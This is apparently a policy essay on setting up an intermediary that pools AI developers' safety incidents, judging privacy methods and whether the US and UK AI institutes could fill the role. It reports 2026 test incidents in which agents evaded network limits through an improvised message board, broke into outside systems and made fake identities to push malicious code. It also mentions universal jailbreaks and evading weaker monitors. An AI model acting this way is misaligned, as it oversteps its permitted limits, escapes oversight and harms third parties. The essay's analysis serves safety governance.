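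The intermediary could add the smaller amount of noise, but this would do little to protect a developer with six incidents. Some results could be about 20 times (e^3) likelier with its reports than without them. As a compromise, the intermediary could set ε = 2 for the whole developer. This would cut the standard deviation to about 4, but some results could still be more than seven times likelier with the developer's reports. Publishing often also weakens the protection. Four quarterly figures at ε = 0.5 each are together only as private as one figure at ε = 2.

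Noise with a standard deviation of 17 would be negligible in a count of a million flights, but it would hide only six flights, not an airline that had made thousands. To hide a whole contributor, the noise must scale with the largest contributor's share of the total. As a fraction of the total, its standard deviation is √2 × share / ε. A developer with 6 of the 20 incidents has a 30% share, so at ε = 0.5 the noise is about 85% of the total. Collecting ten times as many incidents would not lower that percentage if the developer still supplied 30% of them. To reduce the noise to 10%, no contributor could supply more than about 3.5% of the incidents, which requires at least 29 contributors.

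Differential privacy suits a pool with dozens of members of similar size, but a handful of AI developers would get almost no benefit from it. It also works on numbers, so nobody can add Laplace noise to a written account of how a test went wrong.

### The 2026 incidents as a test case

During tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real outside systems. These incidents give some idea of what the developers could have reported through an anonymous channel, and when.

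| Lesson | When somebody could have sent it | When it became public | Would rivals have guessed the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that "offline" tests really are offline | 24 July, by Anthropic | 30 July | The testing company probably, the developer perhaps not |
| Look for agents that leave each other messages and get around network limits | Late May, by OpenAI | In outline on 21 July, in detail in August | Probably not in May, easily after 21 July |
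| Don't set tasks that have no permitted solution | August, by several organisations | August and September | Hard to pin on one source |
| Models may explain away evidence that a target is real | Partly in July, properly in September, by Anthropic | The same | Yes, because Anthropic had already described the case |

An intermediary could have sent a warning to check internet access almost at once, because it needed only one line, with no names or further analysis. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found its first three incidents by the next day. Irregular told OpenAI about the fault on 29 July, so a warning sent on 24 July would have reached OpenAI five days earlier, a useful but modest improvement on hearing from the supplier. In a slightly longer notice, the intermediary could also have told developers to agree with their testers on whether a test should be online at all. Sabin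 reported, citing an unnamed source, that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on this.

Irregular's customers relied on it to keep tests isolated, so they might well have thought of Irregular when they read such a notice. Guessing the developer would have been harder in July, because at least four had been affected and each recipient could rule out only itself. But by September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all come forward, and Sabin described Google as one of the only labs that had not, so a notice about "another developer" would have pointed to Google and very few others.

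OpenAI's near miss in the spring is the strongest argument for an anonymous channel. In late May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and obtaining forbidden internet access. This was more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. There was no victim or publicity yet, so a carefully worded warning could probably have reached other developers without identifying OpenAI.

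But the OpenAI managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has since started to introduce a new process for reporting safety issues internally, as Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). Developers need a process like this before an intermediary can collect anything, because they can't submit near misses they haven't recognised.

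The intrusion also showed that technical detail alone need not identify a developer, at least for a few days, even when the detail is public and the victim has the logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July and described an attack by an autonomous AI agent. Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know which model was responsible, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone could download. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after its own security alert, and announced it the next day.

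People outside the company can find other traces, though. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published their findings. If OpenAI had already sent an anonymous report about agents writing to an abandoned website, every recipient would then have known who sent it.

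The lesson about impossible tasks benefits most from pooling. In some of the UK institute's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. In the test behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task. Any one of these cases could be a quirk of a particular model or test, but together they suggest that developers should check that a task has a permitted solution and give the model a way to stop. Impossible tasks don't explain all the misconduct, because the UK institute also saw it in runs with sound instructions. An intermediary could have circulated the lesson as coming from several organisations, without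 any one of them standing out.

Lessons about how models behave take longer to get right. In July Anthropic treated its incidents mainly as operational failures and thought that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. By September it had rerun the models from points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour as the signs of a real target grew stronger, and held back only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased and that its own earlier claims about what Claude believed had been too strong. An intermediary that had sent out the July interpretation would have had to correct it, so it would have done better to share only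 the advice about internet access in July and wait until September to explain the models' reasoning.

### What would help

The intermediary could publish lessons instead of statistics. For example, a notice could advise developers to confirm that their test machines cannot reach the internet. Its wording would be the same whichever company prompted it, and it would contain no total from which a developer could subtract its own figures. Before sending a notice, staff could check whether at least two other contributors might plausibly have been the source, and rewrite it if not. Readers could not tell from such a notice whether the fault is common. The intermediary could partly make up for this by saying that "several developers" have seen the fault, but only once at least three have.

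An institute could also ask all its contributors to search their records for a fault before it publishes anything. In July this would probably have turned up cases at OpenAI, Meta and Google, which would have strengthened the lesson and hidden Anthropic among them. The request would reveal that someone had found the fault, but not who. The search would take time, so an urgent warning should go out first.

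Broad categories help when they hide the model, the month and the victim, but a useful notice still describes the fault precisely. "A model affected a system outside its test" identifies nobody, but it is too vague to be useful. The intermediary could instead warn that fictional companies in tests may share names with real websites, without revealing whose model attacked such a site.

Delaying publication works well for statistics but badly for warnings. An evaluation score loses most of its commercial value once the model is on sale, so publishing it six months later does the developer little harm. Delaying the July warning by six months would have pushed it to January 2027. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that by early August Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests. A warning that came so long afterwards would have been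 almost worthless.

More contributors would make it harder to guess who submitted a report. The pool could admit smaller developers, testing companies and the institutes themselves, so that a report about a failed test might have come from either the developer or the testing company. But ten small companies with no incidents would not hide one large company with six, because that company's share of the total would stay the same. The intermediary would also have to remove duplicates, since the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI could each have reported the UK episode.

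Cryptography can protect contributors from the intermediary itself. In one method, called secret sharing, a developer with 6 incidents splits that number into random parts that add up to it, such as 41, −73 and 38, and sends each part to a different computer. Every other developer does the same. Each computer adds the parts it receives, and the three sums add up to the total number of incidents across all developers. No operator can learn any developer's count unless all three collude. Related methods let companies check whether they have seen the same malicious account or attack without revealing the rest of their lists.

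Encryption does not change what a developer can infer from the total. If the total is 20, developer A can still subtract its own 6 to get the combined count for the other four. Encryption also cannot show whether a developer counted honestly, and comparing long transcripts for a common fault would be far harder if nobody could read them. It would be useful for a few narrow questions, but it could not replace an analyst who sees the records.

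### Do developers need anonymity at all?

Developers already report many incidents under their own names, so they may care less about anonymity than about the consequences of reporting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all admitted to break-ins within about two months. Anthropic's admission is the most impressive because it could probably have kept quiet. It now plans to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, and OpenAI has its own framework.

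The other disclosures are weaker evidence of openness. Hugging Face described the intrusion before OpenAI came forward, and the Wall Street Journal reported Google's incidents before Google confirmed them. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki until outside researchers exposed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. Companies may be willing to disclose what others have found or soon will, but still not share their near misses.

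The law gives them little reason to do otherwise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web pointed out that the wiki episode does not clearly fit either category.

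Admitting to an incident can also harm a developer. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) gave OpenAI about two weeks to answer a list of questions, one of which quoted what a staff member had told Time magazine about related incidents inside the company. The senator was entitled to ask, but seeing a colleague quoted this way may make other employees less candid.

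Incident reports are unlikely to stay anonymous because too many people know about the incidents, so a developer gains more from rules on how regulators and courts may use its report. Near misses need both anonymity and such rules, and anonymity has a reasonable chance of working for them. Training methods and the scores of unreleased models are themselves commercial secrets, so the intermediary should pass on a general lesson or nothing. It can promise never to name a source, but not that the source will stay anonymous, because with five contributors someone may guess.

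## What can the US center do, and is it independent enough?

Because so few developers would contribute, none could count on staying anonymous, and each would have to trust whoever holds its records. The US center has some of what an intermediary needs. It employs capable people, already handles unreleased models and has agreements with five leading developers. But no statute defines its job, it has little money and no permanent head, and during 2026 the White House took over directing much of its work.

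### Mandate, money and staff

The center began with President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Congress has never written the center's duties into law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists them as managing voluntary agreements with developers, testing their models and foreign ones, and, in theory, coordinating other agencies' work on AI risks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also made the center industry's main government contact for testing, joint research and developing best practices.

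A pool of safety data could fit under joint research or best practices, so Lutnick could probably set one up without new legislation, and he or a successor could close it just as easily.

The center cannot make a developer hand over information, and it cannot order anyone to act on its findings. This need not disqualify it, because MITRE cannot compel airlines either, but MITRE has CAST to turn its findings into safety measures. Nobody at the developers or elsewhere in the federal government has to listen to the center, and it seems that few people did in June 2026.

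That month the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that the center appears to have tested a model days before it went offline, but that the results had little influence. The decision to impose the controls came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Companies seem to know which officials have influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that when Amazon had concerns about safety at Anthropic, its point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

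A potential contributor should worry more that the center is part of the same department that imposed the controls. A developer that told the center about a badly failed safeguard would also be telling the department that can take its model off the market. The FAA has power over airlines too, but MITRE stands between the FAA and the airlines' records.

Congress gives the center $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer estimates that the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both budget comparisons imply that the UK institute has between $80 million and $90 million.

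Pooling safety data would strain the center's budget. If the center spent its entire $15 million on a search as large as Anthropic's, it would have about three cents per transcript. So it would have to rely on developers to search their own records, and then compare the much smaller number of suspicious cases they sent in.

Skill is less of a problem. The center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its models, and Transformer describes the center's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that had not been released.

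In the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, both companies listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. The center may have found flaws that the companies did not credit to it or could not mention, since some of its work can be classified. But a developer deciding where to send its data can judge the center only by the work it knows about.

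### What the testing agreements allow

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. The center planned to work closely with the UK institute to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

Elon Musk's company xAI had an agreement with the office by March 2025, when Musk was also driving DOGE, the government's cost-cutting effort. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that the office had been bracing for DOGE's cuts and looked especially vulnerable because most of its employees were still on probation. It survived with help from Congress and the tech industry, but for a time the owner of one developer had a say in whether the office that tested its rivals would continue. Airlines would hardly have trusted MITRE with their safety data if the owner of one airline could have shut it down.

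On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the center had renegotiated to reflect instructions from Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios reported that, according to a spokesperson, the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memorandums. The agreements cover five developers in all, but not Meta, although one of its models was involved in the summer's break-ins.

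Under the agreements, developers let the center test models before release. They often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the underlying model can do. The center also assesses models after release and can test in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the center convenes.

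NIST's announcement did not include the text of the agreements, and its summary mentions no term that would let the center pass one developer's lessons to another. The summary says the agreements support "information-sharing", but in a sentence about improving products and informing the government. Later that month the Commerce Department deleted a webpage about the agreements and never explained why, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026).

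People who test five companies' models will learn things from one that help them test the next. They could probably warn all five about a general type of fault without breaching anyone's confidence. But a cautious government lawyer would want explicit permission first, and developers would want to know that their rivals had signed the same terms.

The agreements were also designed for testing, which needs different material from a pool.

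| | Airlines' agreements with MITRE | Developers' agreements with the US center |
|---|---|---|
| What they supply | Flight data and employees' reports | Models, often with weakened safeguards |
| Who may see it | MITRE's analysts, and working groups during approved studies | The center's staff and evaluators from across government |
| What comes back | Benchmarks, studies and safety measures for all members | Feedback to the developer whose model the center tested |
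| Limits on use | No punitive, commercial, competitive or litigation use | NIST's announcement gives none |

A government tester with a copy of Claude or Gemini would not have found the fault at Irregular, because it was in the network around the developers' own tests. To find such faults, the center would need developers to sign new agreements to supply logs and incident reports. The center currently invites in evaluators from other agencies, but the new agreements would have to bar those agencies from seeing any record that identified a company.

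### How the White House took charge

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him after four days. The Next Web attributes the removal to his ties to Anthropic, and Transformer attributes it partly to the administration's antipathy towards the company. OpenAI or Google could fairly have objected to Burns, because the head of an intermediary should not be close to one contributor. But if officials removed him because they disliked Anthropic, they made the center less neutral.

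The administration gave no detailed public explanation. Anthropic had reason to suspect hostility, because the government had already designated it a supply-chain risk. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the government did so after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

At about the same time, Lutnick asked two people from the White House to help manage the center: Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported this in October, citing The Information, so the White House had helped run the center for about six months before most people knew.

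Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. An official said the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had taken charge of NIST only at the end of June, became the center's acting director as well. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but in early November Raman was still doing both jobs.

#### The June order

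On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work. They have to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, but this requirement was added only after the May draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, lists it as one of two notable changes. The other was to the length of access, which the draft had set at up to 90 days and some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14 days.

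The NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources. A company that joins for those reasons may share no more than it has to.

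Developers that take part are supposed to get "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. But under its closing provisions, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a contract or a statute.

Trump also ordered the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would be close to an intermediary. It would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check that they were real and help to distribute patches. It deals with flaws in software, so it would not cover a model that escapes from a test or a safeguard that fails. But the administration had evidently accepted the case for pooling one kind of safety data. The order assigns the center no part in the clearinghouse.

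#### The halt to publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, the center was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials believed the order had assigned a new group to do work the center was already doing.

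In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. In November the center was still not publishing.

Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of how well a model finds software flaws, or what information it can provide about pathogens, could help people who want to cause harm. That risk would justify withholding particular results, but not stopping all public reports for five months.

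The instruction concerned public reports, so the center may still have been able to send private notices to developers. But private notices would not reach organisations outside the pool, which in July 2026 would have included testing companies and smaller developers.

The greater problem for an intermediary is that the White House stopped the reports so easily. Officials could block a private notice in the same way, perhaps because it embarrassed a favoured company or a government department, and the developers that needed the warning might never learn it existed.

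#### A private framework and a public accord

On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies at the White House to present the scheme Trump had ordered in June, and the companies agreed to it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish the details, which only a select group of companies would know.

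Nolan pieced together some details of the framework. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national-security risks, although one person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration would review models close to launch, keeping them in high-security environments and logging access in detail. A pool of raw transcripts would need the same precautions. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

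A Semafor columnist suggested that the administration was not hiding much, because its methods for judging these models hardly existed yet. That may well be right, but a company would still not know who would read its records or what those readers could do with them, whereas the airlines' agreements with MITRE specify both.

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that each company would establish internal controls, have an independent auditor check them and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the accord also includes protections against unintended access to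 systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to appoint about ten people to oversee it.

None of the commitments in these accounts requires a company to tell the center or another developer about an incident. The auditors report to the company's own board. If the accord had been in force in July and Anthropic's auditor had found the open internet connection, neither Anthropic nor the auditor would have had to warn Google. The audits could still help a later pool of safety data, because a company with working controls is more likely to notice its near misses. But ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would check that companies were keeping their promises.

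#### Reporting to the White House

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and so now coordinates the government's AI policy. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

On 12 October, Reuters relayed The Information's report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told AP that the White House arrangement was informal. They spoke anonymously to protect staff still at the center.

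### Does closeness to the White House help?

Supporters of the arrangement have a point that it could increase the center's influence. In June the center was isolated within the Commerce Department, and the people deciding what to do about Anthropic's models seem to have paid little attention to its tests. Moving closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money, as some people argued in AP's report.

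It could also give the center better access to classified expertise. Staff may need classified information to judge whether a model's advice on pathogens is dangerous, and the NSA may recognise a hacking technique a civilian analyst has never seen. If pooled records showed several developers' models breaking into the same hospital software, officials who worked with the national cyber director could probably warn hospitals faster than a small office at NIST.

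But contributors also have to trust the center to treat them alike and not to pass their admissions to anyone who could use them against them. Critics told AP that the center might alter or mute its findings to please the tech industry. A developer that has fallen out with the administration would instead fear harsh treatment. In 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, removed a director who had worked there and restricted exports of its models. There may have been good grounds for some of this, but Anthropic's lawyers would still hesitate to send an unpublished account of a failed safeguard to officials who report to the same White House. Another company could be in the same position after the next quarrel or election.

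Informal reporting makes misuse harder to detect. The FAA could hardly get an airline's name from MITRE without the airlines noticing, but an official at the center could mention a developer's name in a White House meeting without any contributor finding out. AP's sources described a new chain of command and the worries it raised, but they gave no example of the White House changing a finding or obtaining a company's secrets. The risk is still serious enough to discourage voluntary reports.

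Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The center is such an agency on paper, but it is now much better suited to classified testing than to collecting candid records of developers' mistakes. Developers can reasonably send it models to test, because the NSA's help is valuable there and the results belong partly to the government that produced them, but they would be unwise to give it those records.

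### What the Great American AI Act would change

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order. The draft would establish the center in law and authorise $100 million for it, ten times the center's current annual appropriation. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

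The center would also gain duties that resemble a regulator's. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), all frontier developers would have to report "critical safety incidents" to its director. Large developers would have to hire independent verification organisations to audit them twice a year, and again whenever the director asked. The director would license these auditors and receive their reports. Auditors could refer violations to the federal or state attorneys general, and would have to do so if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers that broke the rules could face civil penalties.

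This would solve some of the problems of a voluntary pool. Meta would have to report along with everyone else, and no developer could look safer by staying out. Auditors might also find incidents that a developer had missed. With $100 million, the center could afford to analyse what it received.

Developers would probably be less candid about near misses. Suppose an engineer discovers that a safeguard failed for a week but nobody exploited it. If this does not count as a critical safety incident, the developer can choose whether to tell the center. The director who reads the report could call for an extra audit. The auditor, who needs the director's licence to stay in business, might find a violation and refer it to the attorney general. A prudent company lawyer would advise saying nothing, or sending the bare facts without the engineer's opinion of what the company should have done differently,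 which is what other developers would have learned most from.

The evidence for this comes from aviation, where the FAA kept reporting voluntary for the same reason. Nobody has compared voluntary and compulsory reporting among AI developers. Some developers might be frank with a quasi-regulator, since OpenAI and Anthropic already publish accounts of their models' misbehaviour.

Congress could also separate the two roles, as in aviation, with the center receiving compulsory incident reports and another body collecting voluntary reports of near misses. If the center kept both roles, it would need a rule against using voluntary reports to trigger audits or penalties, and developers would have to trust the director to obey it.

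The draft would do less for the center's independence. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, so a president could presumably still arrange for a director to leave after four days. Transformer reports that one section would move the center out of NIST, but it would stay in the Commerce Department. The reporting and auditing rules would also expire after three years, far less time than it took to build trust in ASIAS.

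The draft's sponsors had not yet introduced it when Transformer assessed its prospects. The draft would override some state laws on AI development, a provision most Democrats found too broad. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. The provision has probably become harder to pass since Democrats swept the midterm elections in November.

Other parts have a better chance. In July a bipartisan group of six House members proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face prompted this interest, and another serious incident could move Congress quickly.

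A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would suit an intermediary better. It would write the center's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most the House's current spending ceiling allows. That is only about a quarter of the UK institute's budget. The bill also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War Department. They argue that Commerce's mission to promote economic growth can conflict with safety.

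The bill would make the center harder to abolish without giving it power to punish the companies whose trust it needs. To turn the center into an intermediary, Congress would also have to restrict who else in government may see a developer's records, and require the center to send lessons back to developers even when the White House would prefer that it didn't.

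## What can the UK institute do, and would developers trust it?

The UK institute does not answer to the White House, has far more money than the US center and still publishes its findings. A developer that has fallen out with the Trump administration might well prefer to send its records there. But the institute cannot demand anything from a developer, and it relies on American companies for access to most of the leading models.

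### A research body inside a ministry

The institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament has never defined its job in law, so ministers can easily change that job, as they changed its name in 2025. The department would hold any records a developer sent, which would bring them within reach of Britain's freedom of information law. The same department wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

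The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for companies building the most powerful models. Two years later, with Labour in government, the institute still lacked direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that in October 2026 the government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and call for international regulation. A British law that forced developers to report incidents would give them the same reasons for caution as the Great American AI Act. A short act that protected voluntary records and limited what the institute could do with them would help a data pool more.

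The institute does have influence. When Transformer compared the two bodies in summer 2026, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations defend their networks. If pooled records revealed an urgent danger, staff would know whom to contact, and those people would probably listen.

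The institute has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to a government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). But even if it spent its whole budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million on a search as large as Anthropic's, it would have less than 20 cents per transcript. It has released software for analysing transcripts in bulk, but its own check for models deliberately underperforming in tests covered only about 2,700 transcripts. Like the US center, it would need developers to search their own records first.

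### What developers have agreed to

On its blog, the institute (AISI) describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. AISI also announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the day the US center announced its own agreement with Microsoft. The Microsoft collaboration covers evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards and studying how society can withstand the risks. AISI has not announced a partnership with Meta or xAI on its blog.

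Developers let the institute query particular versions of their models, sometimes before release or with different safeguards from the public version. The institute often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further), and it warns that it may therefore underestimate what the model can do. Querying a model lets staff see how it behaves, but doesn't give them the developer's logs or internal account of what went wrong.

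Developers already accept that officials outside the institute will see some of their results. Until December 2025, the institute shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Sharing that widely makes sense for a finding that a model can help someone build a weapon, but it would be far too broad for an engineer's account of a failed safeguard. A pool would therefore need separate agreements stating who could read each record and for what purpose.

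The institute's conduct suggests that it keeps results private before a model's launch but is willing to publish unfavourable ones afterwards. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's launch. In September it had reported that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often in one kind of simulation than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI either could not stop that report or chose not to. A tester needs to be free to publish unfavourable results, but contributors to a pool would want a firm rule that the institute never names them without permission.

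### From one company's model to another's

In the summer of 2026 the institute found a weakness, mainly in one company's model, and then looked for it in a rival's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that on 28 July staff detected unusual data transfers out of the institute's systems. The episode involved 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

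Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to press its maintainer into approving the code. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims through software they already trust.

The institute's own choices may have contributed. Besides giving the agents internet access, it had disabled some of the developers' safeguards and had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Staff ended the tests, and by 6 August the institute had published a 35-page technical report, so anyone, including Google and Meta, could read about the weakness within nine days of its discovery.

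The institute then ran simulations to test whether a newer OpenAI model would attempt the same kind of attack. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than its predecessors. On 12 October it set out the technical practices it thought frontier developers most urgently needed, and on 23 October it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

MITRE did much the same when it took a problem with terrain warnings in Northern California and searched for it across the country. The institute's episode is good evidence that it could do an intermediary's analysis, but weaker evidence that it could collect the data, because the failure happened in its own test and it already had the logs. The institute also publicly named both models, which would not be possible in a confidential pool.

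An earlier case stayed private for longer. In 2025 the US center, in partnership with the UK institute, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in the companies' systems. Both companies improved their security and described the changes in blog posts, as NIST reported that September. Rivals could learn from the posts only what the two companies chose to include. Before the posts appeared, a third developer with the same flaw might have remained exposed unless one of the institutes had warned it directly.

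The institute also publishes general attack methods. In February 2026 it described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for defeating the safeguards of even the best-defended models. Any developer could then test its own model against the technique, but attackers could read about it too. A pool would give the institute a regular way to warn every contributor before it published such a technique.

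### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, is the closest the institute has come to producing the combined findings expected of an intermediary. It draws on two years of the institute's own tests of more than 30 AI systems. Staff focused on language models released between 2022 and October 2025 that were among the most capable and the most likely to be used in high-stakes settings. They also included some open-source models to see how quickly capabilities were spreading.

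| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cybersecurity tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

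The first three rows show the best models rather than typical ones, and their figures quickly became outdated. The institute estimated in the report that the length of cybersecurity task a model could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, it had found that the pace was faster.

The report does not label results by company. One system in its safeguard comparison, for example, appears only as "Model B". But many charts plot performance against release date, so a rival with a list of product launches could probably guess which model set a new record. That guess would do little harm, because most of the models were already on sale and a record is flattering, but guessing which company's safeguards failed in ten minutes would be more damaging.

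Developers could learn most from the findings on safeguards. For every system it tested, the institute found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that robustness depended most on how much effort a company put into its defences. It also found that companies often protected their models well against biological misuse and much less well against other kinds.

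The report warns that an attacker might talk to a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot understand. An intermediary would send similar warnings. Any developer that uses a small model to monitor a large one could check for this problem without knowing whose system led to the warning.

A developer that already had its own results from the institute could also compare them with the published range, much as an airline does on MITRE's portal. But it could not look up the seven-hour attack or find out how the other company responded. The institute withheld details of its riskiest tests to prevent misuse. It was also writing for a wide audience. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the aim as cutting through hype and misinformation. The institute could privately send developers a more technical version that includes the attacks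 and repairs.

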